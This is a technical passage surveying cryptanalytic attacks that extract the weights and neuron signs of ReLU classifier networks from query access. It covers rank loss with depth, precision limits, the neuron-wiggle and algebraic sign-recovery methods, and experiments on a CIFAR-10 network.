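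To test neuron $k$ of layer $i$ near $x$, the attacker needs a $\Delta$ for which $A^{(i)}\Gamma\Delta$ is zero in every position except the $k$-th. Finding one for each of the layer's $d_i$ neurons requires at least $d_i$ degrees of freedom.

### A two-layer example

Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons in each hidden layer, and the first layer's values before activation are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. At the input (1, 2) these values are 3 and −1, so the first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and the layer outputs (3, 0). If the attacker changes the inputs by small amounts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the outputs change by $(\delta_1+\delta_2,\,0)$. This change depends only on the sum $s=\delta_1+\delta_2$, so the attacker has lost one of the two degrees of freedom.

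Let the second layer's values be $2z_1+z_2-4$ and $z_1-3z_2-5$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the first layer's outputs. At $(z_1,z_2)=(3,0)$ they are 2 and −2, and the attacker's change of $s$ in $z_1$ moves them by $2s$ and $s$. To test the first neuron, the attacker would have to move its value by 1 and the other value by 0. That requires $s=\tfrac12$ and $s=0$ at once, so the test fails.

After the second layer's ReLUs, the change is $(2s,\,0)$. Half of the second layer's neurons are inactive too, but the attacker still has one degree of freedom because the weight matrix spread $s$ over both neurons. If the second layer had instead passed each number straight to its own neuron, its values would have changed by $(s,\,0)$, and an inactive first neuron would have blocked $s$ completely.

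### The ranks in a network of 256-neuron layers

Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured these ranks in their eight-layer test network, written 3072-256^(8)-10, which sorts small colour photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The ranks are averages over 10,000 random inputs. The last column gives the values that would result if every layer halved the attacker's control.

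| Layer under attack | Measured degrees of freedom | If control halved at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 ± 8 | 128 |
| 3 | 80 ± 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 71 ± 7 | 32 |
| 5 | 68 ± 6 | 16 |
| 6 | 68 ± 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 68 ± 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 68 ± 6 | 2 |

The rank levels off for the same reason as in the small example. Each weight matrix spreads the remaining directions over all 256 neurons of the next layer, so the active neurons usually preserve all of those directions. The rank falls further only when a layer has fewer active neurons than remaining directions.

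The attacker seems to lose more control in this network than chance alone would explain. If every neuron were independently active half the time, a layer would have 128 active neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 8, which matches the first row. The smallest of seven such counts averages about 117, so the attacker would still have about 117 degrees of freedom at layer 8. The measured figure falls to 80 after two layers, which suggests that well under half of the second layer's neurons are active on a typical random input.

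A direct solution for a layer of this width needs 256 independent directions, but the attacker has only 68 from layer 5 on, so depth determines whether there is a shortage. More queries near the same input do not help, since every new equation is a combination of the 68 the attacker already has. The attacker also cannot simply combine equations from inputs in different regions, because the unknown later layers act as a different matrix in each region. The attacker can calculate the shortage from the recovered layers without further queries. But the shortage rules out the direct solution, and in 2020 the only general alternative was exhaustive sign search, with $2^{256}$ combinations for each such layer, where the exponent is the layer's width.

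### Why the layers must shrink by about half

When about half of its neurons are active, a layer of width $d$ passes on at most about $d/2$ directions, so the direct solution works only if the next layer has at most about $d/2$ neurons. Under this rule, eight layers starting at a width of 256 would have 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Among the networks attacked in 2020, 80-40-20-1 follows the rule throughout, while 40-20-10-10-1 breaks it at the last hidden layer, where a search covers only 1,024 combinations.

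The second hidden layer is an exception. If the first layer is no wider than the input, the attacker can usually invert that layer's matrix and choose an input that activates all its neurons. In the small example, (2, 1) is such an input, and the attacker controls both of the second layer's values there. In the CIFAR-10 network, this gives the attacker 256 degrees of freedom at layer 2 instead of the average of 127, which is just enough. To do the same for layer 3, the attacker would need an input that activates every neuron in both earlier layers. Such an input may not exist, because the second layer receives no negative numbers.

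Because the loss of directions levels off, a narrow layer can be easy to solve even deep in a network. For example, the 68 directions that remain after several layers of 256 neurons would typically be enough to solve a layer of 60.

### Weights that a critical point does not reveal

Inactive neurons also leave gaps in the signatures, which the attacker fills by merging partial signatures from several critical points. The number of points required depends on how often the preceding neurons are active.

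If each neuron in the preceding layer is active with probability $p$, independently of the other neurons and across critical points, a given weight is still missing after $m$ points with probability $(1-p)^m$. For a row of 256 weights and $p=\tfrac12$, the expected number still missing is $256/2^m$, which is 16 after four points and 1 after eight. Completing the row takes about nine points on average, and 15 points are enough with 99% probability. Doubling the width adds only about one point to each figure.

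The attacker also has to find these points among those of all the other neurons. If random lines hit the 2,048 hidden neurons of the CIFAR-10 network equally often, the attacker has to collect about 31,000 points to average 15 per neuron.

Rarely active neurons increase the number of points needed much faster than width does. If a neuron is active with probability $p$, the weight from it first appears after $1/p$ points on average.

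| Probability that the preceding neuron is active | Average number of points until its weight appears | Points for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

A single such neuron can therefore determine how many points the attacker needs for the whole row. In a real network, the activations are not independent, because all the points lie on the target neuron's boundary and some preceding neurons tend to switch together. The attacker can sometimes do better than chance by following that boundary until it crosses the boundary of a preceding neuron whose weight is missing.

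Merging partial signatures also becomes harder when few neurons are active. With $p=\tfrac12$, two partial signatures share 64 known positions on average. If every preceding neuron were active only a tenth of the time, they would share two or three. That is too few for the matching rule of Carlini and colleagues, which requires agreement on more than about eight positions for 3,072 inputs (taking the natural logarithm).

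Incomplete coverage mainly increases the number of queries. Computing time rises with it, because the attacker solves a system for each point and compares the results in pairs. Both remain polynomial as long as $1/p$ is at most polynomial in the size of the network. If $p$ shrinks exponentially with depth, the number of points grows exponentially. Ito and colleagues base their objection to polynomial label-only attacks on this possibility.

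### When the active weights have no unique solution

Insufficient rank can prevent the attacker from finding even the weights that belong to active neurons. Suppose two neurons are active in layer 1 and three in layer 2. The attacker then has two degrees of freedom at layer 3 but three weights to find, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the measurements. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, identified this as one reason the 2020 attack produces wrong signatures in deeper layers. In a 784-8^(8)-1 network trained on handwritten digits, they found that only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave a unique solution, and deeper layers were worse. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) treats this problem as more severe than missing weights, because it can stop the attacker from recovering a neuron's signature at all.

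Liu and colleagues argue that the probability of failure quickly approaches 1 as depth increases. Suppose $s$ neurons are active in the layer just before the target, and each of $k$ earlier layers has at least $s$ active neurons with probability $q$. If the layers are independent, the probability that all $k$ have at least $s$ active neurons is $q^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

That holds for a fixed $s$, but $s$ varies from one critical point to another. If the number of active neurons follows the same distribution in all $k+1$ layers, the last layer has the fewest, or ties for the fewest, at an average of at least $1/(k+1)$ of the points. The share of usable points would then fall only in proportion to $1/(k+1)$, and the number of points the attacker needs would grow linearly with depth. For layer 4, where $k=2$, this predicts that at least a third of the points are usable.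 The measured share is far lower, at 6%, so the layers of this network do not behave alike, and neither formula can be relied on to predict how the share falls in other deep networks.

Unlike the preimage test, signature recovery can combine equations from different regions, because a neuron's incoming weights are the same in every region. Ito and colleagues note that a single point may give only a low-rank view of a layer, while many points together cover all of it. The attacker must first work out which points belong to the same neuron, and later attacks do this differently from the 2020 version.

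### Rounding errors

Rounding error adds another problem to those above. Carlini and colleagues measure slopes by subtracting nearly equal outputs, which leaves about 20 binary digits of accuracy in the first layer's weights, an error of roughly $10^{-6}$. They report that this error grows to $10^{-4}$ in the second layer, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third.

Two equations show how an error can grow a hundredfold. Suppose the attacker has to solve

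$$w_1+w_2=2,\qquad w_1+1.01\,w_2=2.01.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.01\,w_2=0.01$, so both weights are 1. Because the two equations are nearly the same, solving for $w_2$ requires dividing by 0.01, and an error of $10^{-6}$ in the measured 2.01 would become an error of $10^{-4}$ in $w_2$. In a deep network, the coefficients on the left also contain errors, because the attacker calculates them from the imperfectly recovered weights of earlier layers.

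Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before they move on to the next. The method assumes that the earlier layers are already accurate, and treats each neuron of the current layer as follows:

1. Use the recovered copy to calculate inputs at which the neuron's value should be zero. This takes no queries.
2. Because the recovered weights are slightly wrong, the true value at these inputs is small but not exactly zero. Search along a short line through each one with oracle queries to find the true critical point nearby.
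3. Calculate the numbers $h$ that enter the layer at each corrected point. Every point gives an equation $w\cdot h+b=0$, and solving them together gives a new estimate of the weights and bias, up to a common factor.

The new estimate depends on the positions of critical points, which the attacker can measure more accurately than slopes. Refinement reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better, a factor of roughly a million. Sometimes the short line crosses another neuron's boundary and gives a false point. To make this rare, Carlini and colleagues choose lines so short that about half the searches find nothing. They also fit the equations with a method that tolerates outliers, and keep the old weights if the new ones are no better.

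A neuron with 256 incoming weights needs at least 256 corrected points, so a layer of 256 such neurons needs at least 65,536. The number of points is polynomial in width, but obtaining them can take up most of the running time. Liu and colleagues cite tests by Foerster and colleagues in which refinement took 33 times as long as signature recovery and 17 times as long as sign recovery.

Limited precision also forces the attacker to take larger steps, which may accidentally switch another neuron, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues use extra queries to check that the output still changes linearly. They also have to set a threshold below which a calculated number counts as zero, and they expect choosing it to get harder in deeper networks.

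Without refinement, an error that grew a hundredfold at each layer would grow by a factor of $10^{16}$ over eight layers, which is about the full precision of a 64-bit number. This growth is exponential in depth, but the attacker could offset it by computing with two more decimal digits per layer, which would slow the arithmetic only moderately. The attacker can't increase the precision of the oracle, however, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and returns the same rounded number when a query is repeated. Past some depth, the attack could therefore fail for lack of precision even if it needed only polynomially many queries and steps.

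## The case for polynomial time: finding each neuron's sign separately

A layer of 256 neurons has 256 unknown signs, which can combine in $2^{256}$ ways. An attacker who can find the signs one at a time, or solve for all of them at once, doesn't have to search those combinations. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used this idea in an attack they presented at EUROCRYPT 2024, a cryptography conference. They keep the 2020 procedure for finding critical points and signatures, but replace the exhaustive sign search with three methods that suit different layers.

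### A system of equations for layers under full control

The attacker picks an input $x$, which need not be a critical point. Near $x$, the layers after the target layer act as a fixed linear map, so a small change in an active neuron's value changes the network's output in proportion. The factor is the neuron's output coefficient, $c_k$ for neuron $k$. An inactive neuron passes nothing on, so its coefficient here is zero. If a small input change $\Delta$ changes the value of neuron $k$ by $y_k(\Delta)$, then

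$$f(x+\Delta)-f(x)=c_1\,y_1(\Delta)+\dots+c_d\,y_d(\Delta).$$

The attacker measures the left side with the oracle and calculates each $y_k$ from the recovered layers and the signatures. Each new $\Delta$ gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown coefficients. The signatures determine each $y_k$ only up to a constant factor, which may be negative. This factor rescales $c_k$, but a zero coefficient stays zero, so the solution shows which neurons are inactive at $x$. The attacker then chooses the signs that match this pattern of inactive neurons.

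Take a layer whose true values are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and suppose the later layers multiply the first neuron's output by 5 near the input (1, 2). The values there are 3 and −1, so only the first neuron is active. The attacker has guessed the wrong sign for the second neuron and calculates its value as $x_2-x_1$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 changes the calculated values by 0.1 and −0.1 and the output by 0.5. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 changes both calculated values by 0.1 and the output again by 0.5. The equations are

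$$0.1\,c_1-0.1\,c_2=0.5,\qquad 0.1\,c_1+0.1\,c_2=0.5,$$

and their solution is $c_1=5$, $c_2=0$. The second neuron is therefore inactive at (1, 2). The attacker's formula gives it the value +1 there, which would make it active, so the attacker reverses its sign.

Finding the signs for a layer of $d$ neurons takes $d+1$ queries, one at $x$ and $d$ near it. It also requires solving one system of equations, which takes about $d^3$ steps with standard methods. The 2020 preimage test requires solving $d$ systems of that size.

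The attacker needs $d$ independent equations, which require at least $d$ degrees of freedom, just as the preimage test does. The deeper layers of the CIFAR-10 test network have 68 degrees of freedom for 256 unknowns, so the equations have infinitely many solutions.

### Wiggling one neuron

The neuron wiggle is meant for the layers where the attacker lacks this control. It is a small input change that changes the value of one target neuron much more than the values of the others in its layer. The attacker applies it at a critical point of the target, where a step in one direction activates the neuron and a step in the other deactivates it. The ReLU passes the change in the target's value on toward the output only on the active side, so the output should change more on that side.

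For each critical point $x^*$, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate from the recovered layers which changes in the target layer's inputs are possible near $x^*$.
2. Project the target's signature onto the space of these changes. Among all reachable changes of a given size, the one in this direction moves the target's value the most.
3. Scale the change down until it switches no other neuron, and calculate an input change $\Delta$ that produces it.
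4. Query the oracle at $x^*$, $x^*+\Delta$ and $x^*-\Delta$.

The attacker can compute the wiggle without knowing the sign, because reversing the signature only reverses the wiggle's direction. As Shen and colleagues point out, the calculation uses no other signature from the same layer. The attacker can therefore process all the layer's neurons in parallel. A wrong guess of the layer's width does not affect sign recovery for the real neurons, and any surplus, non-existent neurons receive random signs.

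### When one comparison misleads

The other neurons in the layer move too, and their effects can hide the target's. Let $S$ be the target's contribution to the change in output on its active side, which is its output coefficient times the change in its value. Let $N$ be the combined contribution of the other active neurons for the same step. For the opposite step, the other neurons contribute $-N$ and the target contributes nothing. The output changes are therefore

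$$S+N\ \text{ on the active side},\qquad -N\ \text{ on the inactive side}.$$

The attacker takes the side with the larger change to be the active one. This is correct when $|S+N|>|N|$. Squaring both sides and subtracting $N^2$ gives the condition

$$S\,(S+2N)>0.$$

If $S$ and $N$ have the same sign, the condition always holds. If they have opposite signs, it holds only when $|S|$ is greater than $2|N|$. A comparison gives the wrong answer exactly when the other neurons' combined contribution has the opposite sign to the target's and is more than half its size. If it is exactly half, the two changes are equal and the comparison gives no answer.

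Suppose the target neuron has incoming weights (3, 4), and one other neuron, with weights (1, 2), stays active throughout. On the target's active side, the wiggle (0.03, 0.04), which points along the target's weights, changes the target's value by 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25 and the other neuron's value by 0.11. (An attacker with this much control would use the system of equations, but a vote uses the same arithmetic.) The output coefficients depend on which later neurons are active, so they differ from one critical point to the next.

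| Critical point | Output coefficients (target, other) | S | N | Size of change, active side | Size of change, inactive side | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.11 | right |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | right |
| 3 | 0.5, −1 | 0.125 | −0.11 | 0.015 | 0.11 | wrong |
| 4 | −1, −2 | −0.25 | −0.22 | 0.47 | 0.22 | right |
| 5 | −1, 4 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.44 | wrong |

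The attacker sees only the two sizes in each row. At the third point the two contributions nearly cancel on the active side, so the change is larger on the inactive side. The majority vote, three to two, still gives the right sign.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues collect 200 votes per neuron, each from a different critical point. They call the share of votes for the winning sign the confidence level. It ranges from 0.5, when the votes split evenly, to 1, when they all agree, and is 0.6 in the example. If the confidence level is below a chosen threshold, the attacker leaves the sign undecided for now.

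Each vote is more reliable when the network has several outputs, because the other neurons are less likely to cancel the target neuron's effect on all of them at once. In this case, the attacker compares the magnitudes of two vectors of output changes.

Three queries for each of 200 critical points and 256 neurons make

$$3\times200\times256=153{,}600$$

queries per layer. This does not include the queries needed to find the critical points.

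### How strong the signal is

A vote's reliability depends on how large $S$ is compared with $N$. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate this for an idealised network in which each neuron's incoming weights are random and their squares add up to 1. Suppose the layer has $d$ neurons and $d$ inputs, and the attacker has $m$ degrees of freedom. The wiggle's length affects signal and noise equally, so it can be set to 1.

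With full control, where $m=d$, the wiggle equals the target's own weights and changes the target's value by 1. For any other neuron, the change is a sum of $d$ products, each about $1/d$ in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of them cancel, which leaves a sum of about $\sqrt d\times 1/d=1/\sqrt d$. The other $d-1$ neurons each change by about this much. Taken together, their changes have a length of

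$$\sqrt{(d-1)\times\tfrac1d}\approx1,$$

the same size as the target's change.

With fewer degrees of freedom, the wiggle has to stay within the $m$ directions the attacker can reach. On average, the part of the target's weights that lies in those directions has a squared length of $m/d$. A wiggle of length 1 then moves the target by only about $\sqrt{m/d}$. The other neurons' weights are random relative to the wiggle whichever way it points, so the noise stays at about 1. This gives

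$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}.$$

The ratio is $\sqrt{68/256}\approx0.52$ for 68 degrees of freedom and 256 neurons, and about 0.71 for 100 degrees of freedom and 200 neurons. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry using the vector of changes in the layer's outputs. With full control, this vector is about $\sqrt2$ times as long on the active side as on the inactive side. With 68 degrees of freedom out of 256, the factor is $\sqrt{1+68/256}$, which makes the vector only about 12.5% longer on the active side.

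One can turn the ratio into a number of votes by assuming that $S$ and $N$ vary independently between critical points, each following a bell curve centred on zero. If $S$ is typically $\rho$ times the size of $N$, a network with one output gives the right vote with probability

$$p=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac\rho2.$$

For $\rho=0.52$ this is 58%, and a majority of 200 votes is wrong about 1% of the time. For small $\rho$, the margin above one half is proportional to $\rho$, so the number of votes needed for a given reliability is proportional to $1/\rho^2=d/m$. Halving the degrees of freedom doubles the number of votes the attacker needs. Even with a single degree of freedom, that number would grow only linearly with the layer's width.

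This is the best argument for polynomial time in the middle layers, where the system of equations fails completely. It depends on the votes being independent and, for every neuron, more often right than wrong. A trained network's weights are not random, so neither condition is certain to hold.

### The last hidden layer

The wiggle is least reliable in the last hidden layer. Only the linear output layer follows, so each neuron's output coefficient is the same at every input. If a neuron's coefficient is much smaller than the others', its signal is weak at every critical point, and adding votes tends to repeat the same mistake. Canales-Martínez and colleagues use the constant coefficients to build a second system of equations.

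The attacker first measures the coefficients. Let $e_k(x)$ be the value of neuron $k$ before the ReLU, calculated with a provisional sign. At a critical point $x^*$ of this neuron, the attacker takes a small step $\Delta$ in both directions. The other neurons' contributions cancel in the sum of the two changes, and the target contributes on one side only, so

$$f(x^*+\Delta)+f(x^*-\Delta)-2f(x^*)=c_k\,|e_k(x^*+\Delta)|.$$

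The attacker knows the last factor and divides by it to get $c_k$. The result is the same whether the provisional sign is right or wrong.

Now let $t_k$ be 1 if the provisional sign of neuron $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The neuron's output is $\max(e_k,0)$ in the first case and $\max(-e_k,0)$ in the second. With an output bias $b$, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_k c_k\big[t_k\max(e_k,0)+(1-t_k)\max(-e_k,0)\big]+b.$$

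Because $\max(e_k,0)-\max(-e_k,0)=e_k$, this becomes

$$\sum_k c_k\,e_k(x)\,t_k+b=f(x)-\sum_k c_k\max(-e_k(x),0).$$

The attacker can calculate everything here except the $t_k$ and $b$. Each random input gives one linear equation, and $d+1$ independent equations determine all the signs and the bias.

Suppose the oracle computes $f(x,y)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+1$, and the attacker has provisional values $e_1=x$, which has the right sign, and $e_2=-y$, which has the wrong one. The measured coefficients are 3 and −2. Queries at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) return 2, −1 and 4, which give

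$$3t_1+2t_2+b=4,\qquad -3t_1+2t_2+b=-2,\qquad 3t_1-2t_2+b=4.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $t_1=1$, and subtracting the third from the first gives $t_2=0$. The attacker keeps the first sign and reverses the second, and the bias is 1.

The method takes three queries per neuron for the coefficients and $d+1$ for the equations, or $4d+1$ in total. The $e_k$ are linear functions of the preceding layer's outputs, so if the last hidden layer is wider than the preceding one, the $e_k$ are linearly dependent and the linear equations alone do not have a unique solution. None of the test networks has such a last hidden layer.

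The table compares the three methods. Here $s$ is the number of critical points per neuron, and $D$ is the larger of $d$ and the number of network inputs. The query counts again do not include the queries used to find critical points.

| Method | Where it applies | Queries per layer | At width 256 | Order of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | layers with at least d degrees of freedom | d + 1 | 257 | d³ |
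| Neuron wiggle | most other layers | 3sd | 153,600 (s = 200) | s·d·D³ |
| Last-hidden-layer method | last hidden layer only | 4d + 1 | 1,025 | d·D³ |

### Tests on artificial networks

Canales-Martínez and colleagues first tested the methods on networks they built to match the assumptions of the signal-to-noise estimate. They drew each neuron's weights at random and chose its bias so that the neuron was active half the time. On a 784-128-1 network, solving the system of equations gave all 128 signs in about 7 seconds, and the last-hidden-layer method took about 19 seconds.

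The 100-200-200-200-10 network is a harder test because its hidden layers are twice as wide as its input. Neither the preimage test nor the system of equations works there, and an exhaustive sign search would involve $2^{200}$ combinations per layer. The wiggle recovered every sign in the first two hidden layers, even where the vote was almost evenly split. It took 16 seconds per neuron in the first layer and 19 in the second, or roughly an hour per layer if the attacker handles one neuron at a time. The last-hidden-layer method recovered the third layer's signs in 36 seconds.

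### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Canales-Martínez and colleagues ran their main test on the CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. It has 1,249,802 weights and biases and labels 52% of the test images correctly, which is typical of fully connected ReLU networks on this task.

They used the system of equations for layers 1 and 2, the wiggle for layers 3 to 7, and the last-hidden-layer method for layer 8. The two algebraic methods found every sign in their layers. For comparison, they also ran the wiggle on all eight layers.

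| Hidden layer | Wrong signs from the wiggle, out of 256 | Confidence threshold for re-examination | Mean time per neuron | Method in the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1,121 s | system of equations |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 185 s | system of equations |
| 3 | 0 | 0.74 | 219 s | wiggle |
| 4 | 0 | 0.74 | 295 s | wiggle |
| 5 | 0 | 0.74 | 201 s | wiggle |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 269 s | wiggle |
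| 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 234 s | wiggle |
| 8 | 4 | 0.77 | 384 s | last-hidden-layer method |

The wiggle got 10 of 2,048 signs wrong. Of the 1,280 signs in the five layers where the combined attack relies on the wiggle, 3 were wrong, all in layer 7. Even one wrong sign would spoil the recovery of the next layer.

The paper's abstract gives a time of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. This excludes the time to recover the signatures, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues took as given, and covers only finding the signs. It is also a projection. They measured an average of 234 seconds per neuron and calculated that 256 cores, each handling one neuron, would finish a layer in about 4 minutes and eight layers in about 32.

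Thirty minutes on 256 cores equals 128 hours, or a little over five days, on one core. The actual combination of methods takes less time on one core, about 83 hours for the five layers that use wiggling and less than four minutes for the other three.

The parallel estimate is optimistic because a layer is finished only when its slowest neuron is. One neuron in layer 7 took 684 seconds, so that layer would take more than 11 minutes with one core per neuron. But the difference between four minutes and eleven, or between half an hour and five days, is small compared with the time an exhaustive sign search would take at this width.

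### Neurons with low confidence

All ten wrong signs fell below the confidence threshold. Canales-Martínez and colleagues set this threshold in each layer so that the 10% of neurons with the least confident votes, about 26 neurons, fall below it. The attacker first accepts the signs above the threshold and then re-examines the remaining neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe the ten errors as fixable with more critical points, but do not report fixing them.

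This remedy may not work for every neuron in layer 7. Of the first 16 neurons, 12 had at least 93% of their votes on the right side, and several were unanimous. Another neuron had only 95 right votes out of 200, and yet another only 87. The totals would lie much closer together if every vote in the layer had the same chance of being right, so the chance must vary from neuron to neuron. More votes will eventually give the right sign for a difficult neuron if that chance is slightly above one half, but they will make the wrong sign look more certain if it is below one half.

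The second case does occur. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found that the number of correct signs in many networks stops rising after 15 to 25 critical points per neuron. Correctly recovered signs usually had confidence above 0.75, while incorrect ones averaged 0.64. They attribute the difficult cases largely to neurons in the same layer with very similar weights. A wiggle that moves one neuron moves the others almost as much, so the noise no longer averages out.

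To test this explanation, they altered two difficult neurons in a network with eight hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. The vote gave the right sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron's weights away from those of its neighbours. Moving the weights closer produced the wrong sign, also with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would not catch the error.

Foerster and colleagues suggest trying every combination of signs for the low-confidence neurons. They found no more than ten low-confidence or wrongly identified neurons in the networks they examined, so there would be at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. But if the number of such neurons grew in proportion to width, the number of combinations would grow exponentially. With a tenth of all neurons in doubt, a layer of 256 would require about $2^{26}$ (67 million) trials, and a layer of 2,560 would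 require $2^{256}$.

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by combining the wiggle with the system of equations. If the wiggle gives a neuron's sign with high confidence, and that sign makes the neuron inactive at an input $x$, then its output coefficient there must be zero and the attacker can remove it from the unknowns. With 68 degrees of freedom in a layer of 256, the attacker needs an input at which at least 188 neurons with high-confidence signs are inactive. The equations then determine the coefficients of the remaining neurons, including those with low-confidence signs. The output coefficients stay the same in nearby regions where neurons in earlier layers have switched but those in the target layer and later layers have not, so the attacker can also add equations from those regions.

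They tried this on the same CIFAR-10 network, again assuming that every earlier layer was correct. They set a limit of one million critical points in total, since some neurons would have needed too many queries to reach 200 points each. The wiggle alone gave 15 wrong signs, in layers 5, 7 and 8, while the combination gave none in layers 2 to 8. In one version of the combination, the lowest confidence level among the neurons the solution relied on was between 0.62 and 0.87, depending on the layer.

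Narrow layers are harder for the wiggle, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected, because short random lists of weights are farther from perpendicular. In a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the wiggle alone found 44 of the 56 signs in layers 2 to 8, while the combined method found all 56.

### What the polynomial claim rests on

Given the signatures and enough critical points, the number of operations is polynomial. For one wiggled layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the formula $s\cdot d\cdot D^3$ gives about $1.5\times10^{15}$ steps, compared with about $10^{77}$ sign combinations. The measured times are consistent with this formula as an upper limit. When Canales-Martínez and colleagues increased the number of network inputs from 256 to 3,072, the time per neuron rose from 37 to 114 seconds. They describe the growth as approximately cubic. Purely cubic growth would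 have multiplied the time by 1,728, so most of the time at the smaller sizes must be spent on work that hardly depends on the number of inputs.

The counts do not establish that a polynomial number of votes gives the right sign. *Normal Alignment* (2026) therefore describes the wiggle as a heuristic, and Chen and colleagues call it polynomial only for some expansive networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn that it may fail if a hidden layer is much wider than the input or than the narrowest hidden layer. The signal-to-noise estimate implies that a layer of 4,096 neurons with 68 degrees of freedom would need 16 times as many votes as a layer of 256, which is still feasible. The greater danger is a neuron whose votes are wrong more often than right, because more votes would not correct its sign.

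They also assume from the start that no two neurons in a layer have the same signature and that the systems of equations turn out to be solvable. They compare the remaining risk of failure to that of most attacks on ciphers, which also work in practice but are not guaranteed to succeed in every case.

Another exception is neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, for which the attacker may find no critical point within a reasonable number of queries. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that such a neuron behaves almost linearly, so the next layer's weights can absorb its effect and the copy remains a close approximation. They found some always-off neurons in their trained networks but no always-on ones. Neurons that rarely switch also slowed the attack. Finding the critical points took about 110 seconds per neuron in the CIFAR-10 network and about 10 seconds in an artificial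 network of similar size. The formula $3sd$ leaves out the work of this search, which depends on how often each neuron switches, and their analysis gives no general polynomial bound for it.

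## Whether the whole attack is polynomial or only the sign step

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential sign search, but their experiments assumed every signature was already known. An attacker has to recover the signatures first, and fast sign recovery doesn't help if that step takes too long or returns wrong weights. Two later groups ran both steps and found that recovering the signatures was harder than recovering the signs.

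### Timing the two steps

Foerster and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) combined the 2020 signature recovery and the neuron wiggle in one codebase. They timed both on networks trained on random data and on standard benchmarks such as handwritten digits, attacking each layer on the assumption that the earlier ones had been recovered correctly. The bottleneck was recovering the weights, not their signs.

They also made the sign step faster. Extra votes stopped helping after 15 to 25 critical points per neuron, so an attacker can use far fewer than the 200 that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used. Going from 200 votes to 15 cuts the work about 13-fold.

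The reported speed-ups vary with the network. The best cases in the poster by Foerster and colleagues are 16.4-fold for the sign step and 2.5-fold for the whole extraction, both on the second layer of networks trained on random data. The paper's abstract gives a 14.8-fold speed-up for the sign step, and its introduction gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.2-fold.

These figures give a rough idea of how the time divides between the steps. Suppose sign recovery originally took a share $p$ of the total, and only that step became faster. The overall speed-up is then

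$$\frac{1}{1-p+p/16.4}.$$

For the overall speedup to equal 2.5, $p$, the share of time spent on sign recovery, must be about 0.64. Even an instantaneous sign step would have made that extraction only 2.8 times as fast. Where a 14.8-fold faster sign step gave an overall speedup of 1.2, sign recovery originally took only about 18% of the time.

A slow step can still be polynomial, so these timings do not settle the question. The failures in deeper layers are a more serious problem. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons (784-16^(8)-1), Foerster and colleagues' code recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in layer 4 and none in layer 8, after more than 36 hours on each layer. Liu and colleagues traced such failures to two faults in the 2020 method that more running time does not fix.

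### False neurons from deeper layers

The 2020 attack assumes that points from deeper layers almost never have matching signatures by chance, so it treats a recurring signature as a neuron of the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues showed that the signatures of such points match systematically whenever the neurons in between are in the same states.

Suppose the attacker has recovered layer 1 and wants layer 2, whose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 3) and (2, −1). A neuron in layer 3 multiplies their outputs by 1 and 2. Wherever both layer-2 neurons are active, its value depends on the outputs of layer 1 through the weights

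$$1\cdot(1,3)+2\cdot(2,-1)=(5,1).$$

Every critical point of the layer-3 neuron in this region therefore gives the signature (1, 0.2). The attacker sees this signature recur and adds a neuron to its reconstruction of layer 2 that doesn't exist in the real network.

The problem is worst in narrow networks. A layer of eight neurons has at most 256 patterns of active and inactive neurons, so a few thousand critical points repeat many of them. Depth makes the problem worse because a smaller share of the points comes from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues used 3,000 critical points to attack layer 4 of a 784-8^(8)-1 digit network and grouped the matching signatures. The 2020 method would have accepted the eight largest groups as the layer's eight neurons, but four of those groups belonged to deeper layers.

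Their repair begins with a test that Carlini and colleagues had used only for tracing boundaries. For each critical point, the attacker extends the supposed boundary through the recovered layers and calculates 100 places where it should cross the boundaries of known neurons, then queries the oracle to check that it passes through them. If it misses even one, an unrecovered neuron has bent it, so the point comes from a deeper layer. A point that passes may still come from a deeper layer, because its boundary may not have met an unrecovered neuron yet. In the example above, the test removed one false group and left four large ones.

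Liu and colleagues therefore also judge whole groups. They discard a group if it is less than a tenth the size of the largest one. For each group, they count the matches among points already known to be deep, and divide by the group's size. A high ratio suggests that the group comes from a deeper layer. The limit on this ratio is 0.1 for networks of width 8 and 0.2 for width 16, with a stricter rule for groups missing at least half their weights.

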